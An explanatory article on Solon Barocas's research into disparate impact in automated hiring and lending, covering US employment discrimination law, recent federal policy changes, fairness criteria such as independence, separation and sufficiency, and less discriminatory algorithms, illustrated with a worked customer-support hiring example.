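# Solon Barocas on disparate impact and the evaluation of AI systems across groups

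## Barocas's work at Microsoft Research and the terms it uses

Solon Barocas studies how automated decisions in hiring, lending and similar fields come to disadvantage some groups, when the law treats that as discrimination, and how to measure it. A computer system that takes neither race nor sex as an input can still reject far more women than men, or more Black applicants than white ones. Most of his work concerns how to show that a system does this, and when an unequal result is wrong.

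Barocas is a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York and an adjunct professor of information science at Cornell University, according to Microsoft Research's profile page *Solon Barocas*. He belongs to Microsoft's FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) research group, as do his co-authors Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach. In December 2014 he and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. He later co-founded FAccT, a stand-alone conference on the same subjects, and was its general chair in 2018.

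Barocas wrote his most widely read paper, with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, before he took his present post. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) asked whether US employment law reaches discrimination that arises from data mining, the automated search for patterns in large sets of records. They posted the paper in August 2014, and the California Law Review published it in 2016. In July 2015, the two prepared testimony for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Barocas was then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, according to the EEOC's *Solon Barocas* (2015). He next held a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research, then joined the Cornell faculty in July 2017, according to the Federalist Society's *Solon Barocas*. He was back at Microsoft by December 2019, when *Roles for Computing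 in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) listed him at both Microsoft and Cornell.

That 2019 paper addressed the criticism that technical work on fairness treats the status quo as fixed. In 2017, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach wrote a short paper on the kinds of harm a system can do. A 2021 paper is about designing evaluations that report a system's performance separately for each group. Barocas's textbook with Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, came out in 2023. His newest papers on discrimination listed in dblp and ML Anthology are *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025) and *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2026). A less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA, is an alternative model that serves the same business goal as well as the original does, but with a smaller disparity between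 groups.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Barocas's papers use the legal terms for the two kinds of employment discrimination that American law recognises. *Disparate treatment* is discrimination that is intentional or explicitly uses a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* arises from a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, and that is unjustified or avoidable. In the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) summarises the first as "formal" or "intentional" and the second as "unjustified" or "avoidable".

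Suppose a company hiring customer-support staff trains a model on past employees' records to predict which applicants will still be in the job a year later, with good reviews. It offers a job to everyone who scores above a cut-off. The application form has no question about sex, but the model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment history, and more women than men among the company's applicants have taken time out to raise children. The gap is then a *proxy*, which is permitted data that correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it.

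If the company subtracted points from every woman's score, that would be formal disparate treatment. If a manager penalised employment gaps in order to screen out women, that would be intentional disparate treatment, even if the form didn't ask about sex. If nobody intended to disadvantage women and the gaps turned out to predict who leaves early, disparate impact would be the only remaining legal theory.

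Courts recognized disparate impact before Congress wrote it into a statute. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required employees to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, as a ban on practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

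### Measuring the gap

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the support company. It makes offers to 50 of the men and 30 of the women, and all 80 accept. Suppose also that someone knew how every applicant would have turned out, including the 120 who got no offer. They could then describe what the model did with four rates.

| Rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group who receive an offer | 50% (50 of 100) | 30% (30 of 100) |
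| Base rate: share of the group who would truly succeed in the job | 50% (50 of 100) | 40% (40 of 100) |
| True positive rate: share of those who would succeed who receive an offer | 80% (40 of 50) | 60% (24 of 40) |
| False positive rate: share of those who would fail who receive an offer | 20% (10 of 50) | 10% (6 of 60) |

A model that made no mistakes would have offered jobs to 50 men and 40 women. So the difference in base rates accounts for half of the 20-point gap in selection rates, and the model's errors account for the other half. The model misses capable women more often, 16 of 40 compared with 10 of 50 capable men. The 40% base rate for women may also be unreliable, because "good reviews" are supervisors' opinions. If supervisors mark women down, the 40% partly reflects their bias.

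Regulators have mostly worked with the selection rate alone. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the *four-fifths rule*. Pandya's *In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination* (2026) explains that the agencies wanted a rule of thumb that would keep their attention on "serious discrepancies". They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, which is well below that threshold. The error-free model would have had a ratio of exactly 0.8 and passed.

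The rule is deliberately simple, and statisticians have complained for years about the errors that result. The ratio ignores the number of applicants. With ten men and ten women, five offers to men and three to women also give 0.6, and one more offer to a woman would raise the ratio to the threshold. Chance often produces a 20-point gap in a pool of 20, but would do so less than one time in a hundred in the pool of 200. The rule can make the opposite error in a very large pool, where selection rates of 50% and 42% pass (the ratio is 0.84) even though chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

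In practice, an employer rarely knows the other three rates in the table, because it sees how its 80 hires turned out but learns nothing about the 120 people it rejected. A test that Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel published in 2025 needs outcomes only for the people selected. They designed it for decisions that rest on a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, and Pandya suggests extending it to employment. The test compares the two groups' selection rates and how often the selected people in each group succeed. If women have the lower selection rate but the women hired succeed more often than the men hired, the employer has held women to a higher standard, intentionally or in effect. In the example, both success rates are 80% (40 of 50 men and 24 of 30 women), so the test is inconclusive. If 27 of the 30 women had succeeded, it would have pointed to a double standard.

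The inference rests on an assumption about the applicants. Let $f_w(p)$ and $f_m(p)$ be the distributions, among women and among men, of the true chance $p$ of success. The ratio

$$\frac{f_w(p)}{f_m(p)}$$

has to rise throughout, or fall throughout, as $p$ increases. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Without it, a group with only a few strong candidates, all of them superb, could show a low selection rate and a high success rate under a perfectly even standard.

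### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A gap in selection rates is grounds for a legal case but does not decide it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim that goes to trial now proceeds in three steps.

The plaintiff must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". In the example, she would point to the score and to the rates of 50% and 30%. Showing that the support team is mostly male would not be enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery relied on the fact that the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite while workers in the other jobs were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific practice responsible. Congress overrode the decision's rule on who has to prove the business justification, but kept this requirement.

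The burden then shifts to the company, which must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase. The company would say that 80% of the people it hired succeeded, while only 90 of the 200 applicants (45%) would have. The score clearly predicts something, but Barocas and Selbst concentrate on whether that kind of prediction should be enough, since data mining exists to find such correlations.

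Even if the company shows business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Say she produces a second model that ignores employment gaps and gives weight to a short writing exercise. Like the first, it selects 80 people, of whom 64 succeed, but it selects 44 men and 36 women, which raises the ratio of selection rates from 0.6 to about 0.82. This second model is a less discriminatory algorithm. The two words on Barocas's slides fit the two ways the company can lose. The impact is unjustified if the company fails to show business necessity, and avoidable if the plaintiff has such an alternative.

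In June 2026 the US Justice Department took a much narrower view of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main illustration is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven faced a possible disparate impact claim because white firefighters had outscored others on a promotion exam, and it threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to be liable. The company in the example would face the same problem if it simply added points to women's scores to close the gap, because it would be using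 sex explicitly.

The Office of Legal Counsel's solution is to treat disparate impact as a means of detecting hidden intent. On its reading, a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and similar practices are presumed to be job-related. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and offer an alternative that is equally effective, taking costs into account. The support company would then satisfy the second step almost automatically, and the case would depend on whether the plaintiff can produce her second model.

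This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The facts give this some support, since Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and imposed a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the reply is much less useful for a learned model, where Barocas and Selbst describe discrimination as "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". If the doctrine exists only to catch likely intent, it doesn't cover most of the cases they worry about.

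The opinion does not amend Title VII and leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, were still in effect when it appeared. They may not last, because by October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

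### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

The hiring example concerns who gets a job, but many complaints about AI systems don't involve an opportunity or a resource. The 2017 paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach drew the distinction that most researchers in the field now use. A *harm of allocation* occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan, from members of some group. A *harm of representation* occurs when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) lists sub-types of harms of representation from the 2017 paper, including stereotyping, denigration, and failures of recognition, in which a group becomes invisible to the system.

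*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Barocas and Wallach co-wrote, gives examples from software that tags photographs with descriptions. Some of these systems systematically tag pictures of female doctors as "nurse". No doctor loses a post as a result, so a disparate impact suit would have little basis. Katzman and colleagues argue that the tagging harms the whole group rather than the particular woman in the photograph, because it helps maintain a social hierarchy. The two kinds of harm are connected. If the support company's managers have absorbed the idea that women do the junior jobs, their reviews of past employees will reflect it, and the model learns from those reviews.

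Barocas's work on law and on evaluation deals mostly with allocation and with *performance disparities*, which are differences between groups in how well a system works on a stated metric. For example, a system might have a true positive rate of 80% for one group and 60% for another. A speech recogniser that makes twice as many errors for one group of speakers also has a performance disparity, although it may not allocate anything. A researcher who reports such a gap still has to say what is wrong with it, because the measurement alone does not identify the harm. Katzman and colleagues sorted existing ways of measuring fairness in image tagging into five families, one of which compares performance across groups, and found that each family could be used to measure any of the four representational harms they had identified.

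## The legal argument about data mining and disparate impact

The first half of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* explains how an employer with no wish to discriminate can still build a model that disadvantages a protected group. The second half concludes that Title VII would do very little about it. Barocas and Selbst go through the steps of building a model in order, because each step can introduce a different problem. The support company from the earlier example, which wants software to pick out applicants who will be "good" employees, could run into all of these problems.

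### How a model comes to discriminate

A computer can't search for good employees until someone has defined "good" as something measurable. Data miners call the outcome they want to predict the *target variable*, and the categories they divide it into, such as "good" and "not good", the *class labels*. Barocas and Selbst mention higher sales, shorter production time and longer tenure as possible definitions. The support company chose a year's tenure with good reviews, but it could have chosen the number of customer problems solved per shift. If the company's rigid shifts drive out more women than men in the first year, the tenure measure will lower women's scores, while the number of problems solved may not. Barocas and Selbst think the choice of definition is at least as dangerous as the inaccurate predictions that most critics of data mining worry about. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*,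 Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC that employers have to consider the likely impact of a definition "from the very outset".

The company then supplies *training data*, the records of past employees from which the model learns what distinguishes the good ones. If prejudice shaped those records, the model will reproduce it. Suppose 60 of every 100 women on the support team did good work, but supervisors gave good reviews to only 45 of them. A model that matched the records perfectly would reject the other 15, and a check against the same records would find no mistakes.

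Something like this happened at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where staff wrote a program to do the first round of admissions based on past decisions. By 1979 its choices matched the selection panel's 90–95% of the time, according to the AI Incident Database, and in 1982 the school gave it the whole first round. The panel had been turning away women and ethnic minority applicants with credentials as good as other applicants'. The high match rate, which looked like success, meant the program had copied the panel's bias.

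Fairer reviews would not always solve the problem. In a footnote to their testimony, Barocas and Selbst point out that a hostile workplace can make people perform worse, so even accurate records of their work can reflect the effects of discrimination.

Prejudice can also come from a system's users. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up ads for arrest records than searches for white-sounding names. The advertisers had not targeted those names. Google ranks ads partly by how likely people are to click on them, and Sweeney suggested that the system had picked up the prejudices of the people clicking. Barocas and Selbst thought LinkedIn's Talent Match, which recommended candidates to employers, could pick up prejudice in the same way if employers kept passing over members of a protected group.

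Training data can also leave people out. Street Bump, an app for drivers in Boston, used the motion sensors in their phones to report potholes to the city. Fewer people in poor neighbourhoods had smartphones, so if the city had relied on the app, it would have sent its repair crews to wealthier ones. The support company has a similar problem if it has employed very few people over 50. The older employees who excelled may have had quite different backgrounds from the younger majority, and the model will mostly give weight to the backgrounds of the majority.

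*Feature selection* is the choice of which facts about each person the model receives. For example, employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook a larger share of the capable people in those groups. The support company's form records that an applicant spent three years out of work, but not what she did during that time, so the model can't distinguish a woman who ran a charity's helpline from one whose skills have lapsed. Better data would help, and the 2015 testimony describes recruiting tools that used unusual sources of information to find overlooked candidates and made employers' workforces more diverse. But better data costs money, and Barocas asks in his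 slides whether the cost can justify assessing some groups less accurately than others.

Even if the company gets all of this right, the model may still penalise employment gaps, because gaps do predict who leaves early and women have more of them. Barocas calls this the problem of *redundant encodings*, in which other data still contain information about group membership after the designer removes the group variable. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. It stopped using that measure because residential segregation makes distance a proxy for race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature may track group membership, or how useful it must be to justify using it anyway.

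The last mechanism, which they call *masking*, is deliberate. A manager who wanted to hire fewer women could choose employment gaps as a criterion because they track sex, or deliberately train the model on skewed records, and then say that the computer decided. Barocas and Selbst accept that this could happen but worry more about unintentional discrimination. Intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it.

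### Why business necessity may excuse a model that works

Disparate treatment covers little of the discrimination that data mining can produce. It covers masking, which is intentional, but the plaintiff has to prove the intent behind a model that may look just like one built without that intent. If nobody intended to discriminate, the plaintiff has to rely on disparate impact, which is analyzed in three steps.

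Barocas and Selbst assume that she can show the gap in selection rates and focus on the company's defence. A court would first ask whether the trait the company wants to predict matters for the job. An employer could lose at this step if, for example, it rejected someone because an ad next to a Google search suggested they had a criminal record. It would struggle to justify that decision if a record is irrelevant to the work. But staying for a year and earning good reviews obviously matter in customer support.

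Courts must also decide whether the model predicts the trait well enough, and they disagree about how strict to be. Some require a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, and others require a significant correlation with job performance, but a test does not have to be perfect. The Uniform Guidelines require employers to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact, and Barocas and Selbst see two ways to validate a data-mining model. *Criterion-related validity* requires data showing that the procedure predicts, or significantly correlates with, important elements of job performance. *Construct validity* applies when the model estimates a human trait such as honesty, and the employer must show both that the procedure measures the trait and that the trait matters for the work. The support company would choose criterion-related validity and cite its hires' high success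 rate as evidence.

Almost any data-mining model that an employer adopts will pass, because data mining is designed to find statistical relationships with the outcome. Barocas and Selbst conclude that unless someone can show that the relationships are spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless" the model's use, even when those relationships reflect past prejudice or flaws in the data.

The testimony divides the problem models into "too good" and "not good enough". A model that relies on employment gaps is too good if its predictions are correct. The inequality it picks up exists outside the model, and the model has no error that a court could order the company to fix.

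Barocas and Selbst doubt that the law can do more about models that are faulty because of biased reviews, skewed samples or crude features, even though a repaired model would in principle be the alternative practice that the plaintiff needs at the third step. With no unbiased records to compare against, the faulty model will appear to perform well on standard tests. If nobody can find the cause of the disparity, the plaintiff can't describe the repair. An employer that bought its software from a vendor often can't alter it, so it has hardly "refused" to adopt a better version. Only a much stricter rule, under which a test must measure a true minimum requirement for the job, would reliably catch these models, and they admit that it would "all but halt" data mining.

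The pessimism about the third step was reasonable in 2015, but it has held up less well than the rest of the argument, because later research on less discriminatory algorithms found that equally accurate alternatives are often available. The problem at the second step remains. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to the paper written as a fictional court's opinion, considers a model that predicts a legitimate goal and still has a disparate impact. The fictional court would make the employer explain why its score correlates with job performance, not just show that it does. That would stop an employer from relying on a correlation that nobody understands, but it would not stop the support company, which has a good explanation: people with employment gaps tend to leave sooner.

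### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Barocas and Selbst trace the difficulty to a disagreement about what antidiscrimination law is for. On the *anticlassification* view, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by group, so an employer should judge every applicant without regard to race or sex. On the *antisubordination* view, it is wrong because it entrenches a group's lower position, and a practice that does this is objectionable even if it ignores race and sex.

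Correcting unfair reviews and filling in a skewed sample satisfy both views. Their supporters disagree when the records are accurate. If women at the company took career breaks because childcare fell to them, and breaks do predict early departure, a supporter of anticlassification would not object to the score. A supporter of antisubordination would say that the model turns one disadvantage into another. But adding points to women's scores would mean sorting applicants by sex, which anticlassification opposes.

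The company also cannot simply clean its data, because it would need to know how past employees would have performed without the discrimination, and no record contains that. In *Discrimination by Database*, an early review of the paper, Grimmelmann (2014) writes that individual acts of discrimination "dissolve into the dataset", while past discrimination is present throughout it.

The Office of Legal Counsel applied the anticlassification view broadly in its June 2026 opinion. It wrote that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cited a 2011 appeals court decision that extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex. On this reading, the support company might be liable for retraining its model to narrow the gap, even if the new model never receives anyone's sex. Yet the same opinion allows a plaintiff to win by producing an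 equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. It's hard to see how a company could adopt such an alternative before anyone sued without having the purpose that the office forbids.

Barocas and Selbst make one suggestion that largely avoids the clash, which is to change the job. An employer can change who succeeds by offering training or a more family-friendly workplace. If the support company let people choose their shifts, employment gaps might stop predicting early departure, and a model trained on the new records would have no basis for penalising them. But the change takes years to show up in the data, and it doesn't help the women the company has already turned down.

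### Whether the law suits algorithms better than people

Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, describe a near-consensus among scholars that existing civil rights law can't keep up with algorithms, and argue that this view is wrong. They cite Barocas and Selbst among the scholars who identified the dangers. They also cite the law professor Pauline Kim, who in 2017 called disparate impact doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven employment decisions.

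Pauline Kim based her solution on the text of Title VII, which makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Kim reads this as a direct ban on *classification bias*, meaning the use of classifications, such as a model's scores, that deepen inequality along those lines. Under this reading, an employer could no longer defend a biased model just by showing that its scores correlate with some measure of performance. It would have to show that flaws in the data or the model had not produced the disparity.

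This directly addresses the weakness that Barocas and Selbst identified. It would help most with models that are not accurate enough, and its effect on accurate ones is less clear. It would also require courts to depart from the three steps they now follow. The provision does have a connection to disparate impact, since Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, notes that it is the only part of Title VII that the Supreme Court cited in *Griggs*. But the Court cited it in a footnote without explanation, so *Griggs* gives little guidance on what the provision covers.

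Kim and Eisler want to keep the doctrine as it is. Their case rests on three properties of algorithms:

- **Consistency.** An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager's judgment of two identical résumés may depend on mood or the time of day. Language models add some randomness, but the pattern across many applicants stays stable. Kim and Eisler cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues that measured racial and gender disparities in language models' scores for about 361,000 résumés.
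- **Replicability.** Anyone with access can rerun the model with altered inputs. A plaintiff can remove a feature or retrain the model, and measure how much the disparity changes.
- **Flatness.** An algorithm is a single fixed process, without a human being's mixture of explicit criteria, hidden bias and office culture.

They draw a contrast with *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), which involved about 1.5 million potential claims. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not identified a common way in which thousands of managers used their discretion. Title VII requires plaintiffs to identify a "particular employment practice", which is much easier when the practice is a screening model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues had already argued in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) that the ambiguity of human decisions makes discrimination extraordinarily hard to detect.

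This is a convincing answer to the detection problem, because someone who has the model and a set of applicants can measure the gap without understanding how the model works. Flatness is the weakest of the three properties. Kim and Eisler themselves describe hiring systems in which separate algorithms do the intake screening, résumé parsing and final scoring, so a plaintiff may still have to work out which algorithm is responsible.

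Kim and Eisler argue that an employer claiming business necessity will have to justify the particular features and weights in its model, which will be hard for a company that can't interpret its own model. But criterion-related validity requires evidence that a procedure predicts performance, and an employer can produce that evidence for a model it doesn't understand. Replicability helps the employer here as much as it helps the plaintiff, since the support company can rerun its model on past applicants and document how well it predicts. Kim and Eisler's answer is that plaintiffs can now build and test alternatives at the third step. But they concede that correcting a disparity may require a redesign that takes protected groups into account, which the Constitution may not allow.

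Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result, not the selection rates for each group. Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Civil rights testers, who have long posed as tenants to expose discrimination by landlords, could send synthetic applications to hiring systems. Employers could report their algorithms' outcomes by race and sex, as many already do for their workforces. Regulators could have the right to demand aggregate results, but not source code.

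Selbst and Barocas looked outside civil rights law in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Selbst and Barocas argued that this power already covers discriminatory AI, and that the FTC could develop rules case by case, as it had for data security. The FTC could pursue the vendor that sold the support company its model, whereas most discrimination laws don't reach such vendors. It could also act on products that work worse for some groups, such as a speech recogniser, even where nobody has lost a job or a loan. Because it can investigate on its own initiative, nobody would have to discover the harm and sue first. An accurate model's benefits could still outweigh the injury, and the approach depends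 on the FTC being willing to use its power this way.

### The federal retreat and the claims that survive

Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). Its stated aim is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds, because those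 parts applied to unintentional effects.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. Barocas and Selbst had worried that data-mining models would pass validation too easily. The office would largely free employers from having to validate their models, since it considers the EEOC's validation rules unlawful. Its strict test of causation also excludes disparities that come from "external factors", and employers will probably use that exclusion to defend proxies. A company that scored applicants by their commute could argue that segregated housing caused the disparity and its model merely measured distance.

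As of October 2026, the EEOC had proposed withdrawing its guidelines but had not issued a final rule. Withdrawal would remove the four-fifths rule and the federal validation standards, but the three steps are in the statute, and only Congress can repeal them. Crowell expects the opinion's arguments to reappear in court, although a later administration could reverse the opinion.

The most important private lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The plaintiff applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. Many of the rejections arrived outside business hours, and one came less than an hour after the application. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed disparate impact claims to proceed against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software. This partly solves the vendor problem that Barocas and Selbst described, because the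 company that can change the model is now a defendant. In May 2025 the court let the case proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler treat this as evidence that an algorithm is the kind of practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*.

Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The collective action also concerns age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute that gives employers an easier defence, so even a trial might not settle how business necessity applies to an accurate model.

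Illinois state law now also makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees in a protected class, whatever the employer intended.

Private plaintiffs and states will get less help from the EEOC, which can investigate an employer without waiting for an applicant to work out what happened. In 2023 the agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. That was explicit discrimination, which the agency can still pursue. A rejected applicant would find it much harder to spot the effect of the support company's model, and the government has told its agencies to leave such cases alone.

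## The mathematics of fairness criteria and less discriminatory models

The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates. Researchers have proposed dozens of other quantities that a fair model might have to equalise across groups. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reduce them to three basic criteria.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

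The textbook's chapter *Classification* defines each criterion as a relationship between three variables. $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the true outcome (such as whether an applicant would succeed in the job), and $R$ is the model's score or decision. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

| Criterion | In symbols | For a yes-or-no hiring decision |
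|---|---|---|
| Independence | $R \perp A$ | Every group has the same selection rate |
| Separation | $R \perp A \mid Y$ | Every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate |
| Sufficiency | $Y \perp A \mid R$ | The people selected succeed equally often in every group, and so would the people rejected |

Independence suits someone who thinks that every group has an equal claim to the jobs. Separation allows selection rates to differ if a larger share of one group can do the work, but capable applicants must have the same chance in every group. Under sufficiency, a score means the same thing in every group, so if 70% of the men who score 7 succeed, 70% of the women who score 7 do too.

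Developers often get sufficiency without trying. *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any adjustment for fairness, its scores meant nearly the same thing for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Requiring sufficiency would therefore change little about how companies build models. Independence demands more, but an employer can satisfy it in bad faith by hiring from two groups at the same rate while choosing carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen employees will do worse, and their group will acquire a bad record.

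### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 are qualified. Its model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It therefore selects 50 people from group A (40 qualified and 10 unqualified) and 32 from group B (16 qualified and 16 unqualified).

This model satisfies separation exactly. It fails independence, and its selection ratio of 0.64 fails the four-fifths rule. It also fails sufficiency, because 80% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with only 50% of those it selects from group B.

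Better tuning can't fix this. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

$$\text{selection rate} = \text{FPR} + p\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

$$\text{share of selected people who are qualified} = \frac{\text{TPR}\,p}{\text{TPR}\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p)}$$

When two groups have equal error rates (separation) but different base rates, their selection rates can be equal (independence) only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model's decisions don't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. Separation also conflicts with sufficiency, because the share of selected people who are qualified rises with the base rate unless the model makes no false positive errors. Independence and sufficiency conflict because a group's base rate is the average of the success rates among its selected and rejected members, weighted by the proportion of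 members in each category. Two groups that matched on all of these numbers would have the same base rate. So when base rates differ, a useful model that makes any false positive errors can satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

The psychologist Richard Darlington made a similar argument about educational tests in 1971. Computer scientists rediscovered the problem during a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, as Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both races, according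 to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018).

ProPublica objected that the tool failed separation, and Northpointe defended it by appealing to sufficiency. Both had their numbers right. Recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants, so no tool that made such errors could have met both standards. Alexandra Chouldechova soon proved a version of this result, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

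The proofs don't show which standard matters more. The textbook argues that error rates deserve attention because they show who is harmed by a model's mistakes. A false positive from COMPAS can keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime. Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. A score can therefore predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how often one of them commits crimes.

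The textbook uses 2003 Federal Reserve data on the credit scores of 174,047 people to show what each criterion would cost a lender. In its example, a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. A single cut-off for everyone earned more than separation did, and separation earned more than independence. Independence, which requires equal approval rates, also made the false positive rate, the share of bad risks who got loans, more than three times as high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants. Those loans could hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. The lender would need different cut-offs for different races to meet either separation or independence, which invites a claim of disparate treatment.

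### Equally accurate models with different selection rates

An alternative model is just as accurate as the employer's, although the employer might argue that its ratio of 0.64 is unavoidable in an accurate model.

| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Alternative, group A | Alternative, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 50 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Qualified people among them | 40 | 16 | 37 | 18 |
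| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 14% | 22.5% |

The ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. The employer loses almost nothing, getting 55 qualified people out of 80 instead of 56 out of 82. But the error rates are now unequal, since a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of being selected in group B and a 74% chance in group A. Someone who cares about separation would keep the original model, while a plaintiff in a disparate impact case would present the alternative as a less discriminatory algorithm.

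Such a model is mathematically possible, but the employer may not have the data to build it. The alternative selects four more people from group B, two of them qualified, so the additions are as good on average as the 32 people the original model selected. Lowering the cut-off for group B would usually add weaker candidates than that, because the model rated the next people in line lower. The employer would probably need information that better distinguishes the strong candidates in group B.

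Such alternatives are often available because of *model multiplicity*, the existence of many models that are equally accurate but produce different decisions about individuals and groups. The statistician Leo Breiman described this in 2001, and Emily Black, Raghavan and Barocas gave it this name in 2022. A developer chooses which features to include, which records to train on and which random numbers start the training. Each choice can change who gets selected without changing overall accuracy.

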